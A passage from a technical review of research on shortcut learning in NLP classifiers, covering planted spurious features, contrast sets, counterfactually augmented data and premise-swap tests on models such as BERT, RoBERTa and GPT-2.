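The random examples rule out the longer training as an explanation. The same procedure raised PAWS accuracy from 34.5% to 48.8%, although the result varied a lot between runs, and accuracy on QQP fell by about two points. The gain was smaller on FEVER, where the task is to decide whether evidence supports a claim. Accuracy rose from 57.7% to 61.0% on a challenge set designed to detect classifiers that ignore the evidence.

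Part of the gain on HANS may come from a shift in BERT's probabilities rather than a better understanding of word order. Yaghoobzadeh and colleagues examined the probability of entailment that BERT gave each HANS pair and found that the ordinary classifier could already distinguish entailments from non-entailments to some extent, but only with a very high threshold. With the usual threshold of 50%, it labeled too many pairs as entailments. After the second round of training, 50% was the best threshold.

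The formula for λ would suggest roughly this pattern. All HANS pairs have high word overlap, so the shortcut raises the log-odds of entailment by about the same amount for each of them and leaves their order unchanged. A classifier can then have poor HANS accuracy even though its probabilities rank the pairs fairly well. Researchers could check for this by also reporting the quality of that ranking, but most of the studies here report only accuracy.

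Extra training on the bag-of-words model's forgettable examples didn't improve accuracy on three other difficult NLI sets, including one made up of pairs that are hard for a hypothesis-only model. This suggests that the extra training mostly corrects the shortcuts that the bag-of-words model can learn.

A classifier also needs the supporting examples. When Yaghoobzadeh and colleagues trained BERT only on its own 17,748 forgettable examples, it scored 49.6% on MNLI and 37.9% on HANS, compared with 74.7% and 50.8% for an equal number of random examples. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning with InterpoLated Learning* (2025) reports a related experiment that removed all MNLI entailments with high word overlap and all contradictions with a negation word in the hypothesis. A classifier trained normally on the remaining examples scored only 58.9% on MNLI and 54.3% on HANS. Word overlap still predicts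 the label after this removal, because the remaining high-overlap pairs are all non-entailments. The classifier can therefore learn the opposite shortcut, which fails on the half of HANS that consists of entailments.

### Planting a shortcut

Nobody knows for certain whether a classifier has learned a natural shortcut, so it is hard to tell whether a test's result is correct. Researchers can instead add an artificial feature to the training texts and choose how often it occurs with each label. They can then see whether the classifier learns the feature and whether a proposed test detects it.

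Zhang, Setty and colleagues (2024) used planted phrases to evaluate DISCO, a method that searches for rules such as "if the text contains this phrase, the classifier predicts negative". DISCO first collects phrases that are frequent in the training data and strongly associated with one of the classifier's predictions. It then inserts each phrase into training texts for which the classifier gives both labels a probability near 50%, and reports a rule if the average probability of the predicted label rises above 70%.

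Zhang, Setty and colleagues planted phrases, or decoys, at the start of either 20% or 80% of the training texts in four datasets. The decoys included "one two three four" for one label and "ten nine eight seven" for the other. Either 60% or 90% of the texts with a decoy had the decoy's label. At the 80% and 90% settings, DISCO found decoys in every dataset except SST-2, including all of those in MultiRC, a reading comprehension dataset. A strong link with the label made a decoy easier to find than a high frequency did.

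The threshold of 0.7 may explain that. Suppose the labels are equally common and a classifier gives a decoy exactly the weight that the data justify. A decoy with a 60% link then raises the predicted probability for a neutral text from 50% to only 60%, which is below the threshold, while one with a 90% link raises it to 90%. DISCO could miss the 60% decoy even though the classifier had learned it.

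DISCO may also fail to detect a decoy because the classifier never learned it. Accuracy on the test set can't show whether this happened, because the test texts contained no decoys. The paper describes the effect on test performance as minimal in its results, although its abstract mentions a loss of 18.8%. To know whether DISCO missed a decoy that the classifier had learned, one would have to add the decoys to ordinary test texts and see how often the predictions change.

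### Planted actors' names

Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025), in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, tested whether a classifier relied on a shortcut they had planted in its training data. They shortened IMDb reviews to two sentences and inserted one actor's name into some of the positive reviews and another's into some of the negative ones. They then fine-tuned GPT-2, an older language model, to classify the reviews. The test set had about 10,000 reviews, each in three versions: with the original name, the "positive" name and the "negative" name. Because only the name changes between versions, a difference in accuracy shows that the classifier relies on the name itself.

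When each name appeared in 72 training reviews (about 0.3%), the classifier correctly classified 84.1% of positive reviews with their original names, but only 54.3% when the "negative" name replaced them. Its accuracy on negative reviews fell from 69.9% to 33.4% when the "positive" name replaced the original names.

Those figures are averages over four training runs with different pairs of actors. The next table shows how many points of accuracy each classifier lost on negative reviews when the "positive" name replaced the original.

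| "Positive" name | In 0.1% of training reviews | In 0.3% | In 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morgan Freeman | 16 | 24 | 82 |
| Meryl Streep | 1 | 51 | 68 |
| Tom Hanks | 0 | 41 | 70 |
| Cate Blanchett | 15 | 30 | 73 |

At 1%, the classifiers got fewer than one in ten of these reviews right. At 0.1% (about 25 reviews), two of the four had learned almost nothing about the name. The names may explain the differences between classifiers, for instance because GPT-2 already associates them with good or bad films, but with one run per pair the differences could also be due to chance.

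In all these runs, the name occurred with only one label, so λ is infinite at every frequency. A classifier that matched the training data perfectly would get every contradicting review wrong, even at 0.1%. The classifiers behaved differently because they had only partly learned the rare names. The effect of a shortcut therefore depends on how many examples contain it as well as how reliable it is. When Eshuijs and colleagues paired a name with its usual label in only 80% of cases, the average loss at the 0.1% frequency was still 4 points.

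They also used the planted names to compare ways of detecting shortcuts. Each method scores every word in a review for its influence on the prediction, and a good method should score planted names higher than random names. Their own method was the best overall. It identifies the attention heads, the parts of the model that carry information from one word to another, that directly push the prediction towards a label. LIME, an older method that deletes words and measures how the prediction changes, ranked planted names above random ones about as well, but its scores for the two groups were closer together. A third method, integrated gradients, did worse. The comparison somewhat favours the new method, because they developed it by studying how GPT-2 processed the same planted names.

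Switching off the attention heads that the method identified reduced the average loss caused by a contradicting name from 30 points to 6. Accuracy on reviews with their original names barely changed. This confirms that those heads were responsible for much of the effect, at least for this kind of shortcut in GPT-2.

### Planted writing styles

A shortcut can be a style or concept as well as a word or phrase. *Navigating the Shortcut Maze* (2024) plants all of these, with a setting that controls how strong each shortcut is.

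Kasa, Raavi and colleagues planted a style in the training data to settle a disagreement about two types of classifier (*Generative vs Discriminative?*, 2026). A discriminative classifier, such as a fine-tuned BERT, learns to predict the label from the text. A generative classifier learns how probable each text is given each label, then picks the label that makes the text most probable. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025) reports that generative classifiers did better on image and text data that differed from the training data, and suggests this is because they have to model the whole input.

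Kasa and colleagues had a language model rewrite SST-2 sentences in either Gen Z slang or Shakespearean English while keeping the sentiment. In the training data, they varied the link between positive sentiment and slang, and between negative sentiment and Shakespearean English, from 50/50 (no link) to 90/10. In the test data, the styles were random. They compared BERT with a generative GPT-2 by each model's performance on its worst of the four combinations of sentiment and style.

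With the 90/10 link, worst-group accuracy was about 27% for BERT and close to zero for GPT-2. By the formula, a classifier that relied on style only as much as the data justify would still correctly label a sentence with a misleading style if its content favoured the correct label by more than nine to one. The content of most sentences in film reviews probably favours the correct label more strongly than that, so both models seem to have relied too heavily on style, especially GPT-2.

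Kasa and colleagues also report overall accuracies of about 90% for both models. These figures can't come from the test with random styles if the four groups are about equal in size, because a classifier that gets one group entirely wrong can't score above 75%. A classifier that predicted the label from style alone would score 90% on texts with the 90/10 link, so the figures may come from such texts.

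They argue that GPT-2 isn't just worse at reading one of the styles, because it would then do equally badly on positive and negative sentences in that style. This doesn't quite follow, since a classifier that can't understand Shakespearean English may label all of it negative, which would hurt only the positive sentences. The better evidence is that GPT-2 fell further behind BERT as the link got stronger. But GPT-2 was behind at every strength they tested, so some of the gap probably has another cause.

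BERT and GPT-2 also differ in design and pre-training. For a fairer comparison, Kasa and colleagues trained small discriminative and generative networks of nearly equal size on artificial numerical data, where a misleading feature agreed with the label 90% of the time. The generative networks again did worse on the minority group. This supports the claim that generative training doesn't automatically protect against shortcuts, though it doesn't show that generative classifiers are worse in general.

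### How planted shortcuts differ from natural ones

Kasa and colleagues also compared the two types of classifier on CivilComments, but those results are much harder to interpret. Their smallest generative GPT-2 had a worst-group accuracy of zero, which they describe as a complete failure on the hardest demographic group. Its overall accuracy was 88.6% and its weighted F1 score was 0.833. A classifier that labelled every comment non-toxic would get exactly these scores if 88.6% of the comments were non-toxic, and it would be ignoring all of the text, including identity terms. A similar failure would have been easier to recognise in the SST-2 experiment, where the researchers controlled the labels and the styles.

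The drawback of this control is that results may not carry over to natural shortcuts. A planted phrase can be added or deleted without changing what the text means, but many natural shortcuts, such as negation and word overlap in NLI, can't be changed in isolation. A method that works well on planted names may therefore fail on overlap, where no single word is responsible.

Planted shortcuts are also often stronger and more frequent than natural ones. A decoy in 80% of the training texts is far more common than the subject antonyms that Friedman and colleagues found in 1.9% of SNLI pairs. The planted actors' names are more realistic. In the IMDb data, Friedman and colleagues found a group of names in 174 training reviews, 95.5% of them negative, while Eshuijs and colleagues planted a single name in 72 reviews, all with the same label. But cutting the reviews to two sentences probably made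 the planted names more influential, because the classifier had less other evidence.

Natural shortcuts often occur together, as matching question words and word overlap probably do in QQP, but most planting experiments add one feature, or one for each label, that is unrelated to the rest of the text. If a detection method misses a planted shortcut that the classifier demonstrably uses, that is good reason to doubt the method. Finding the planted shortcut is weaker evidence that the method works, since natural shortcuts are usually harder to isolate.

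## Contrast examples written by rule or by hand

A researcher can test an existing classifier without retraining it by making small edits to test texts and comparing its predictions before and after. Each edited text is called a contrast example. Contrast examples can be written by rule or by hand, and the two methods differ in which prediction counts as a sign that the classifier relies on a shortcut.

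A label-changing edit changes the correct label but leaves the shortcut feature in place. For example, swapping the judge and the actor in McCoy and colleagues' premise keeps the word overlap, so a classifier that relies on it will still predict "entailment".

A shortcut-adding edit adds the shortcut feature to a text whose correct label isn't the one that feature predicts. In SNLI, for example, adjectives that appear only in the hypothesis predict the neutral label, so a researcher might add "sad" to the hypothesis of a contradiction. The pair is still a contradiction, but a classifier that relies on added adjectives will switch to "neutral".

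Edits that add a shortcut test the strict definition of reliance more closely, because they change the shortcut feature itself. Edits that change the label keep that feature constant, so an unchanged prediction shows only that the classifier did not respond to a relevant change. It may have relied on that shortcut or a different one, or it may have failed to process the new wording correctly.

### Edits by crowd workers

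Linguists compare "minimal pairs", words that differ in a single sound, to show that the sound affects meaning. *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data* (Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton, 2019) applied a similar idea to whole texts. Workers hired through Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, edited IMDb reviews and SNLI pairs. The final datasets contain edits by 518 workers.

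The researchers gave each of 2,500 IMDb reviews to two workers, who had to reverse the sentiment, keep the review coherent and make no unnecessary changes. The researchers read every revision, rejected about 2%, and randomly kept one revision of each review. This left 2,440 reviews with a revised version, 488 of them for testing.

For SNLI, workers edited the hypothesis of each pair to fit each of the other two labels, and separately did the same with the premise, so every original pair has four revised versions. Three other workers then judged each new pair. The researchers accepted unanimous verdicts and settled the remaining cases themselves. They discarded about 9% of the data.

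The next table shows accuracy on the original and revised test reviews. The support vector machine (SVM) is a simple classifier that adds up weights for individual words.

| Classifier | Original training reviews | Original test reviews | Revised test reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVM | 1,707 | 80.0% | 51.0% |
| BiLSTM | 1,707 | 79.3% | 55.7% |
| BERT | 1,707 | 87.4% | 82.2% |
| BERT | 19,000 | 93.2% | 88.3% |

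The revised reviews don't seem inherently harder to classify. An SVM trained on revised reviews scored 91.2% on other revised reviews, but only 58.3% on the originals. Some of the drop may come from an unfamiliar style, since BERT learned to tell original reviews from revised ones with 77.3% accuracy.

The simpler models also showed more direct evidence of shortcuts. The SVM treated "horror" as a sign of a negative review and "romantic" as a sign of a positive one. Editors had no reason to change such words, so the words pointed to the wrong label after an edit. Kaushik and colleagues also deleted the edited passages from the original training reviews. The remaining text fits either sentiment, yet the SVM and the BiLSTM trained on it still reached about 58% and 60% accuracy on complete reviews. BERT scored 49.2%, no better than guessing.

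However, the workers had no instructions to preserve known shortcuts and sometimes removed them. One common edit changed the rating, for example from three stars out of ten to eight. Ratings are among the strongest shortcuts that Friedman and colleagues found in IMDb, so a classifier that only looked for ratings would still label these edited reviews correctly. Another worker turned a contradiction into an entailment by changing "The man has no glasses" to "The man wears glasses", which also removed the negation shortcut.

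### Edited premises and hypotheses

The NLI results were worse. BERT trained on all of SNLI scored 90.4% on the original pairs, 74.3% when workers had edited the hypothesis, and 54.3% when they had edited the premise.

The premise edits are easier to interpret, because a hypothesis-only model has a predictable score on them. Each hypothesis comes with two new premises, one for each label that the original pair did not have. The model predicts the same label for all three pairs. If that label is right for the original pair, it is wrong for both new ones; otherwise, it is right for exactly one of them. A hypothesis-only model with 69.0% accuracy on the originals should therefore score about 15.5% on the new pairs, and the BiLSTM that Kaushik and colleagues tested scored 15.4%.

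By the same reasoning, BERT would have scored about 5% if it had ignored the premise. It scored 54.3%, so it clearly uses the premise in many cases. Srikanth and Rudinger later edited premises to examine this more closely.

### Contrast sets by experts

In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) had examples edited by researchers who knew the datasets well, in most cases the people who had made them. The edits were meant to change the correct label but be small enough to preserve any giveaways in the wording. The editors didn't look at a model's predictions while they worked, to avoid targeting one model's weaknesses.

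One set of hand-written contrast examples covers ten datasets, with up to about 1,000 new examples for each. Most examples took one to three minutes to write, but those for a parsing task took 10 to 15 minutes. In one parsing example, the original sentence is "They demanded talks with local US commanders", and the parser should attach "with local US commanders" to "talks". If the ending is changed to "with great urgency", the parser should attach the new phrase to "demanded".

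To check whether the edited examples were simply harder or mislabelled, researchers who had not written them answered at least 100 original examples and their edited versions from each of four datasets. On IMDb, the researchers' accuracy was 94.3% on the original reviews and 93.9% on the edited ones, while BERT's fell from 93.8% to 84.2%. The comparison is less clear for Quoref, a reading comprehension dataset, where the researchers' score fell by 6.8 points and the model's by 15.1.

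The expert edits to IMDb reviews were probably harder for BERT than the crowd workers' edits. Gardner and colleagues edited the same test reviews and used the same BERT setup as the earlier study, but BERT lost 9.6 points on the expert edits, compared with about five on the crowd workers'.

### Scoring a whole set

Gardner and colleagues group each original example with its edited versions and report consistency, the share of these sets in which the model gets every example right. A model can't score well by always giving the same answer, because the labels within a set differ. But consistency also depends on accuracy and on the number of examples in a set, so a low score alone is weak evidence that a model relies on shortcuts.

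For sets with just one edited example, consistency would equal the product of the accuracies on the original and edited examples if errors on the two were independent. The last column below gives that product for comparison. It doesn't come from the paper.

| Dataset | Accuracy, original | Accuracy, edited | Consistency | If errors were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb | 93.8% | 84.2% | 77.8% | 79.0% |
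| PERSPECTRUM (for or against a claim) | 90.3% | 85.7% | 78.8% | 77.4% |
| ROPES (reading comprehension) | 47.7% | 32.5% | 17.6% | 15.5% |
| English parsing | 64.7% | 46.0% | 17.3% | 29.8% |

The parser and the ROPES model have nearly the same consistency, but the parser's is far below what its accuracy would suggest. One would expect this from a model that usually gives the same answer before and after the edit, and so gets one of the two right. Gardner and colleagues think the parser relies on the words up to the preposition, such as "demanded talks with", and makes little use of what follows.

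Johnson and Marasović (2023), in *How Much Consistency Is Your Accuracy Worth?*, developed a more exact version of this comparison. Suppose there are *n* pairs and a model answers *a* of the 2*n* examples correctly. If every way of distributing those correct answers is equally likely, the probability that exactly *c* pairs are fully correct is

P(c | a) = C(n, c) × C(n − c, a − 2c) × 2^(a − 2c) / C(2n, a)

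C(n, c) is the number of ways to choose *c* items from *n*. The first factor counts the ways to choose the fully correct pairs, the second counts the ways to choose the pairs with one correct answer, and the power of two counts the ways to choose which example in each of those pairs is correct. Relative consistency is the probability of getting *c* or fewer fully correct pairs. It is almost zero for the parser and 97.8% for the ROPES model.

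A model's relative consistency can fall even when its accuracy and consistency both rise. With 100 pairs, 65% accuracy and 45% consistency give a relative consistency of 93.0%, while 75% and 55% give 37.1%. The formula treats all examples as equally hard. In practice, both examples in some pairs are easy, which raises consistency and can hide the effect of a shortcut. The IMDb result therefore doesn't rule out that BERT followed shortcuts in some reviews.

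### Three rule-based edits

Rules can automate much of the work of writing contrast examples. *Linguistically-Informed Transformations (LIT)* (2020) describes a system that parses a sentence, applies one or more of seven grammatical transformations, and generates a new sentence from the result. Knowing the new sentence's correct label is difficult. Gardner and colleagues warn that a program that reliably changes the correct label would usually need to be able to do the task already.

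Friedman and colleagues mostly avoid this problem by using edits that add a shortcut but usually leave the correct label unchanged. The inserted words come from features their grammar found in SNLI, such as opposites like white/black or added adjectives like "tall". A rule selects suitable validation pairs and edits the hypothesis so that the pair contains the feature but its expected label differs from the feature's majority label.

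| Edit | Premise | Edited hypothesis | Expected label | Label the shortcut suggests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypernym | A man is smoking at sunset. | A *person* smoking a cigarette. | Neutral | Entailment |
| Antonym | Two black dogs splash around on the beach. | The dogs are playing with a *white* ball. | Neutral | Contradiction |
| Added adjective | A man taking photos of nature. | A *sad* man is taking photos of a wedding. | Contradiction | Neutral |

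The rule for the hypernym edit takes neutral or contradictory pairs whose sentences share a subject, and replaces the subject of the hypothesis with a more general word. The rule for the antonym edit takes entailed or neutral pairs with an adjective on the subject, and attaches the opposite adjective to an object. When the original pair is an entailment, this edit also changes the correct label, so it combines the two designs. The third edit adds an adjective to the subject of a contradiction.

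One original can have several rewrites, for instance one with "person" and one with "human", which together form its contrast set. The error rate is the share of sets in which BERT gives the shortcut's label to at least one rewrite. Friedman and colleagues count a set only if BERT classified its original correctly.

| Edit | Contrast sets | BERT error rate (average of three runs) |
|---|---|---|
| Hypernym | 389 | 21.8% |
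| Antonym | 281 | 71.1% |
| Added adjective | 1,470 | 45.6% |

Leaving out originals that BERT got wrong makes sense, because an error on the edited version would not show any effect of the edit. The measure is also conservative in one way, because it ignores a switch to the third label. If BERT changed a neutral pair to "contradiction" after a hypernym edit, that would not count as an error.

### One failure is enough

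In another way, the measure exaggerates. A set with more rewrites has more chances to fail. If each rewrite fails independently with probability *e*, a set of *k* rewrites fails with probability

1 − (1 − e)^k

| Error rate per rewrite | 1 rewrite | 3 rewrites | 5 rewrites | 10 rewrites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 14% | 23% | 40% |
| 10% | 10% | 27% | 41% | 65% |
| 20% | 20% | 49% | 67% | 89% |

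If each set had five independent rewrites, a hypernym error rate of 21.8% could therefore mean that BERT fails on about one rewrite in twenty. Friedman and colleagues don't report how many rewrites the sets contain. The comparison between types of edit is also uncertain because the adjective sets may be larger. Many adjectives can go before "man", but only a few common words can replace it.

Rewrites of the same text are unlikely to fail independently, though. BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions in the Gardner and colleagues collection, has 339 edited examples in 70 sets, nearly five per set. RoBERTa's accuracy on them was 71.1%. If the errors were independent, consistency would be about 16%, but it was 59.0%, so the errors must be concentrated in certain sets. If the same is true of the SNLI edits, the error rate per rewrite is closer to the published figures than the independent calculation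 suggests. With five rewrites per set, the 45.6% for added adjectives could mean an error rate per rewrite anywhere from 9% to 45.6%. Reporting the average error rate per rewrite alongside the rate per set would remove this uncertainty.

### Checking labels and adding controls

Friedman and colleagues report no human check of the labels their rules assign. This matters most for the antonym edit. Suppose the premise is "A black dog is carrying a red ball" and the rule changes the hypothesis to "The dog has a white ball". The rule labels the pair neutral, but the correct label is contradiction because the ball's colour differs. If BERT answers contradiction, it is marked wrong. Nobody has measured how often this happens, though it would have to happen in a large share of the sets to explain a rate of 71.1%. Having people label 100 randomly chosen rewrites would give a reasonable estimate.

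Even with perfect labels, BERT might have changed its prediction after any edit. The main experiment has no matched edit that changes the text in a similar way without adding the shortcut. For the dogs on the beach, a matched edit could replace "a white ball" with "a heavy ball", since the correct label is neutral for both. If BERT answered "contradiction" for, say, 30% of the sets with such adjectives, only about 41 of the 71 points would be due to the opposite colour. For "person", a matched edit could be "guy", a synonym of "man" that is no more general.

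Friedman and colleagues did include controls in a smaller experiment with hand-written edits. They randomly chose ten SNLI contradictions with opposite adjectives, simplified them, and wrote four control versions and one test version of each. One of the ten follows.

| Version | Premise | Hypothesis | Correct label | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | A white dog running down a path | A black dog running down a path | Contradiction | Contradiction |
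| Control | A white dog running down a path | A dog running down a path | Entailment | Entailment |
| Control | A dog running down a white path | A dog running down a path | Entailment | Entailment |
| Control | A dog running down a path | A black dog running down a path | Neutral | Neutral |
| Test | A dog running down a white path | A black dog running down a path | Neutral | Contradiction |

The test version differs from the control above it only in the word "white", which describes the path and doesn't affect the correct label. BERT gave the expected answer on all 40 controls but labeled nine of the ten test pairs as contradictions. It could handle each adjective separately in the controls, so the errors almost certainly come from their combination.

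This seems to be stronger evidence of reliance than the much larger experiment, even though a 95% Wilson interval for nine out of ten runs from about 60% to 98%. But the evidence concerns only one feature, and the hypernym and added-adjective results still have no comparable control.

### Robust training barely helps with antonyms

Friedman and colleagues then used the same edits to test two training methods meant to weaken shortcuts. One was Just Train Twice, with one epoch in its first stage. The other, DRiFt, first trains a simple model that sees only which grammar rules occur in each pair, then trains BERT with more weight on the examples the simple model gets wrong.

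| Training method | Hypernym errors | Antonym errors | Added-adjective errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 21.8% | 71.1% | 45.6% |
| Just Train Twice | 21.5% | 69.7% | 39.3% |
| DRiFt | 13.0% | 68.7% | 29.4% |

The standard deviations across the three runs range from 0.8 to 8.4 points, so most of the gains from Just Train Twice could be due to chance. DRiFt's gains on hypernyms and added adjectives are more convincing, but DRiFt had an advantage because its simple model used rules from the grammar that supplied the edits.

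Neither method made much difference to the antonym errors. Friedman and colleagues suggest this is because the training data contain few counterexamples. There are only 128 for opposite adjectives, compared with 541 for added adjectives and 4,894 for hypernyms. This fits Reif and Schwartz's experiments, in which reweighting did little once they had removed the exceptions. Friedman and colleagues conclude that collecting more data may work best for such strong shortcuts.

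### Features the writers didn't think of

A contrast example can test only the change its writer chose to make, and different writers choose quite different changes. When two workers in Kaushik and colleagues' study edited the same review, the positions they changed had an average Jaccard overlap of 25.5%, with even less overlap for long reviews.

Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, examined what happens when models are trained on edited examples. They begin with a simple linear model in which some features are real evidence and others are shortcuts. If every edit changes all the real features and leaves the shortcuts alone, a model trained on the original and edited examples learns to ignore the shortcuts. But if the edits change only some of the real features, the others stay the same while the label flips, and the model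 can't distinguish them from shortcuts.

Joshi and He work out when this does more harm than good, for the case where the real evidence and the shortcuts are equally strong. Let *s* be the share of the real signal that the editors change, measured by the squared length of the vector of feature averages. Training on edited data gives a larger error than training on unedited data if

s < (1 + √13) / 6 ≈ 0.767

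The threshold depends on the assumptions, but it is high. Editors could cover three quarters of the real evidence and still make the model worse.

They then sorted the edited SNLI pairs by type of edit and trained RoBERTa on one type at a time, using 700 originals and their 700 edited versions. They also trained a baseline model on the same amount of ordinary SNLI data. The table shows accuracy on three types of test edit.

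| Training data | Test: replaced words | Test: inserted words | Test: negation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SNLI | 75.2% | 74.9% | 69.3% |
| Replaced words | 79.7% | 68.6% | 66.0% |
| Inserted words | 67.8% | 79.3% | 55.0% |

Each model did best on the type of edit it had trained on, and both did worse than the baseline on the other types. The pattern was weaker on BoolQ, where training on replaced words also helped with several other types. Including more types of edit in a training set of the same size improved accuracy on MNLI.

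The edited data also contained stronger versions of familiar shortcuts. Hypotheses with a negation word were contradictions more often than in the original SNLI pairs, probably because adding "not" is an easy way to write a contradiction. On MNLI examples where negation points to the wrong label, accuracy was 55.7% after training on edited data and 63.3% after training on ordinary data.

These experiments are about training, but the table also shows the risk of testing on only one type of edit. A researcher who tested the model in the bottom row only on inserted words would report 79.3% and miss its 55.0% on negation. Gardner and colleagues acknowledge this limit, writing that contrast sets "only have negative predictive power", meaning that failure reveals a problem but success doesn't show that the classifier would handle other edits. They recommend recording the type of each edit when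 writing it, so that researchers can report results by type.

Research on the benefits of edited data is largely compatible with Joshi and He's findings. *Explaining The Efficacy of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (2020), by a group that includes the researchers who collected the edited reviews, reports that adding noise to the edited passages hurts accuracy more than adding it elsewhere. This suggests that the edited passages contain real evidence, though other passages may contain some too. *Improving the Out-Of-Distribution Generalization Capability of Language Models* (2023) also reports that models trained on edited pairs neglect the real features that editors left unchanged, and calls this problem "myopia".

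*Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data* (2020) found that adding edited pairs to the training data was no better than adding a similar number of ordinary pairs. It argues that such contrast examples are still valuable for testing classifiers because experts can aim them at known gaps in the test data. That seems right for shortcuts someone has already identified. Wider coverage requires more varied edits, and Joshi and He suggest having language models write them and people label the results.

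## Replacing one part of a paired input

Hypothesis-only models do well on SNLI, but that doesn't show whether a classifier that sees both sentences ignores the premise. To find out, a researcher can keep the hypothesis, replace the premise with one that makes a different label correct, and see whether the prediction changes. Because the hypothesis stays the same, the researcher doesn't need to know which of its features give away the label.

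### Premises rewritten by hand

Srikanth and Rudinger wrote 600 examples of this kind to test RoBERTa-base, 300 of them from SNLI. They chose test pairs that either a hypothesis-only RoBERTa or a simple model of words and short phrases had labelled correctly, because these pairs probably contained giveaways. One researcher then rewrote the premises to fit new labels, and the other labelled the new pairs without seeing the old or intended labels. The two agreed well (a Cohen's kappa of 0.78, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect).

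In one pair, the hypothesis is "A little girl is riding her ox in a desert". In the original premise, the girl is walking an ox in a green field, so the label is contradiction. In the new premise, she sits on an ox carrying her through the Sahara, so the label changes to entailment.

There are 50 pairs for each of the six possible label changes. The table shows RoBERTa's accuracy.

| Original label | New label: entailment | New label: neutral | New label: contradiction |
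|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | – | 76% | 76% |
| Neutral | 42% | – | 78% |
| Contradiction | 90% | 78% | – |

As with the premise edits that Kaushik and colleagues collected, a model that ignored the premise would score far below the 73% average, so RoBERTa must be using the premise in most of these pairs. The simple model of words and phrases, which also saw both sentences, got only 16% right, so the new premises don't seem to reveal the answer through their wording alone. But the 16% is partly a result of the selection, since Srikanth and Rudinger picked some of the pairs because this model had got the originals right.

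The other 300 examples come from δ-SNLI, where the model has to decide whether a third sentence makes an uncertain hypothesis more or less likely. The third sentence itself contains clues to the answer, and a RoBERTa model given only that sentence reached 65%. Srikanth and Rudinger kept that sentence and rewrote the hypothesis. For example, "Blackout curtains cover the windows" makes it less likely that a concert is taking place at night, but more likely that it is taking place during the day. RoBERTa got about 75% of these right in both directions, and the word-and-phrase model got 24.3%.

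The 42% score on neutral pairs that became entailments stands out. With 50 pairs, its 95% Wilson interval is 29% to 56%, compared with 63% to 86% for a score of 76%, so the difference is unlikely to be chance. RoBERTa still labeled many of these pairs neutral. It may treat added details in a hypothesis as a sign of neutrality even when the new premise supports them. These pairs may also be harder, because an entailment needs a premise that supports every detail, while one conflicting detail is enough for a contradiction.

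Srikanth and Rudinger conclude that models can use the premise to overcome giveaways "in many, but not all, cases". They add that using the whole input is necessary but not sufficient for real inference. This seems fair, but the evidence comes from one model on two closely related datasets, and the accuracies are the best of five training runs. The new premises also tend to support their labels clearly. If a giveaway adds a fixed amount to the log-odds of a label, as in the formula from Matton and colleagues, a clear premise can outweigh it, but the giveaway can still determine the prediction when the premise is less clear.

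### Premises swapped at random

Writing premises by hand is slow. Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023) automated the replacement in *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals*. Their test for NLI works as follows.

1. Run the model on the validation set and keep the pairs for which it predicts entailment or contradiction.
2. Replace each premise with the premise of another randomly chosen pair. The two sentences now have nothing to do with each other, so the correct label is almost always neutral.
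3. Count how often the prediction changes, and average this over five random premises for each hypothesis.

A model that ignored the premise would score 0%. Other tasks have their own version of the neutral label, such as "not a paraphrase" for pairs of questions.

Elazar and colleagues fine-tuned 12 text models, two sizes from each of six families, on eight text datasets. The next table gives the range across models for six of the datasets. RTE is a small NLI dataset with two labels (entailment or not), and WANLI is an NLI dataset that crowd workers and a language model produced together. In SQuAD2.0, the model has to either copy the answer to a question from a passage or indicate that the passage doesn't contain one.

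| Dataset | Most common label | Partial-input baseline | Predictions that changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTE | 52.7% | 52.0–63.2% | 97.0–100% |
| WANLI | 48.3% | 49.0–55.7% | 97.8–99.8% |
| MNLI | 35.4% | 56.4–61.7% | 46.9–81.8% |
| QQP | 63.2% | 74.3–78.8% | 97.1–99.9% |
| PAWS | 55.8% | 53.9–58.6% | 78.7–100% |
| SQuAD2.0 | 33.4% | 93.5–98.5% | 97.6–99.5% |

MNLI is the clear exception among the NLI datasets. Wrong assumptions about the correct label can't explain this, because Elazar and colleagues read 50 of the swapped MNLI pairs and judged that the label should change in all of them, which puts the true share above about 93%. The number of labels isn't the cause either, because WANLI also has three. But the label is much harder to predict from WANLI's hypotheses than from MNLI's, which supports the view that clues in MNLI's hypotheses keep the predictions from changing.

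On MNLI, between 64.3% and 81.8% of predictions changed for 11 of the 12 models. The other, a T5 model, changed only 46.9% of its predictions, but it had hardly learned the task. Its accuracy was 60.9%, only 4.5 points above that of the same model trained on hypotheses alone.

| Model family | Smaller model: accuracy | Smaller model: changed | Larger model: accuracy | Larger model: changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
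| BERT | 83.5% | 74.6% | 86.3% | 64.3% |
| RoBERTa | 86.8% | 73.4% | 90.1% | 69.8% |
| DeBERTa | 90.0% | 78.8% | 91.3% | 68.6% |
| T5 | 85.8% | 81.3% | 89.3% | 71.5% |
| T5, version 1.1 | 60.9% | 46.9% | 90.5% | 79.4% |
| Flan-T5 | 86.1% | 81.8% | 90.4% | 77.1% |

In five of the six families, the larger model was more accurate on MNLI but changed its prediction less often. The exception was the family with the model that failed to learn. This pattern may arise because larger models learn more of the subtle giveaways in the hypotheses, but the experiment doesn't test this.

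### What the swap test misses

A high score is weak evidence that a model does the task properly. Two random sentences share few words, so a model that answers "entailment" whenever the words overlap will change its answer after almost every swap. Elazar and colleagues acknowledge that such a model could get a nearly perfect score and still fail on HANS. This weakness matters most for QQP, where word overlap is the main shortcut, and for RTE, where the test covers only predictions of entailment.

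The test also leaves out every pair that the model originally labels neutral, because the expected label after a swap would be neutral too. Srikanth and Rudinger found RoBERTa's worst failure on those pairs.

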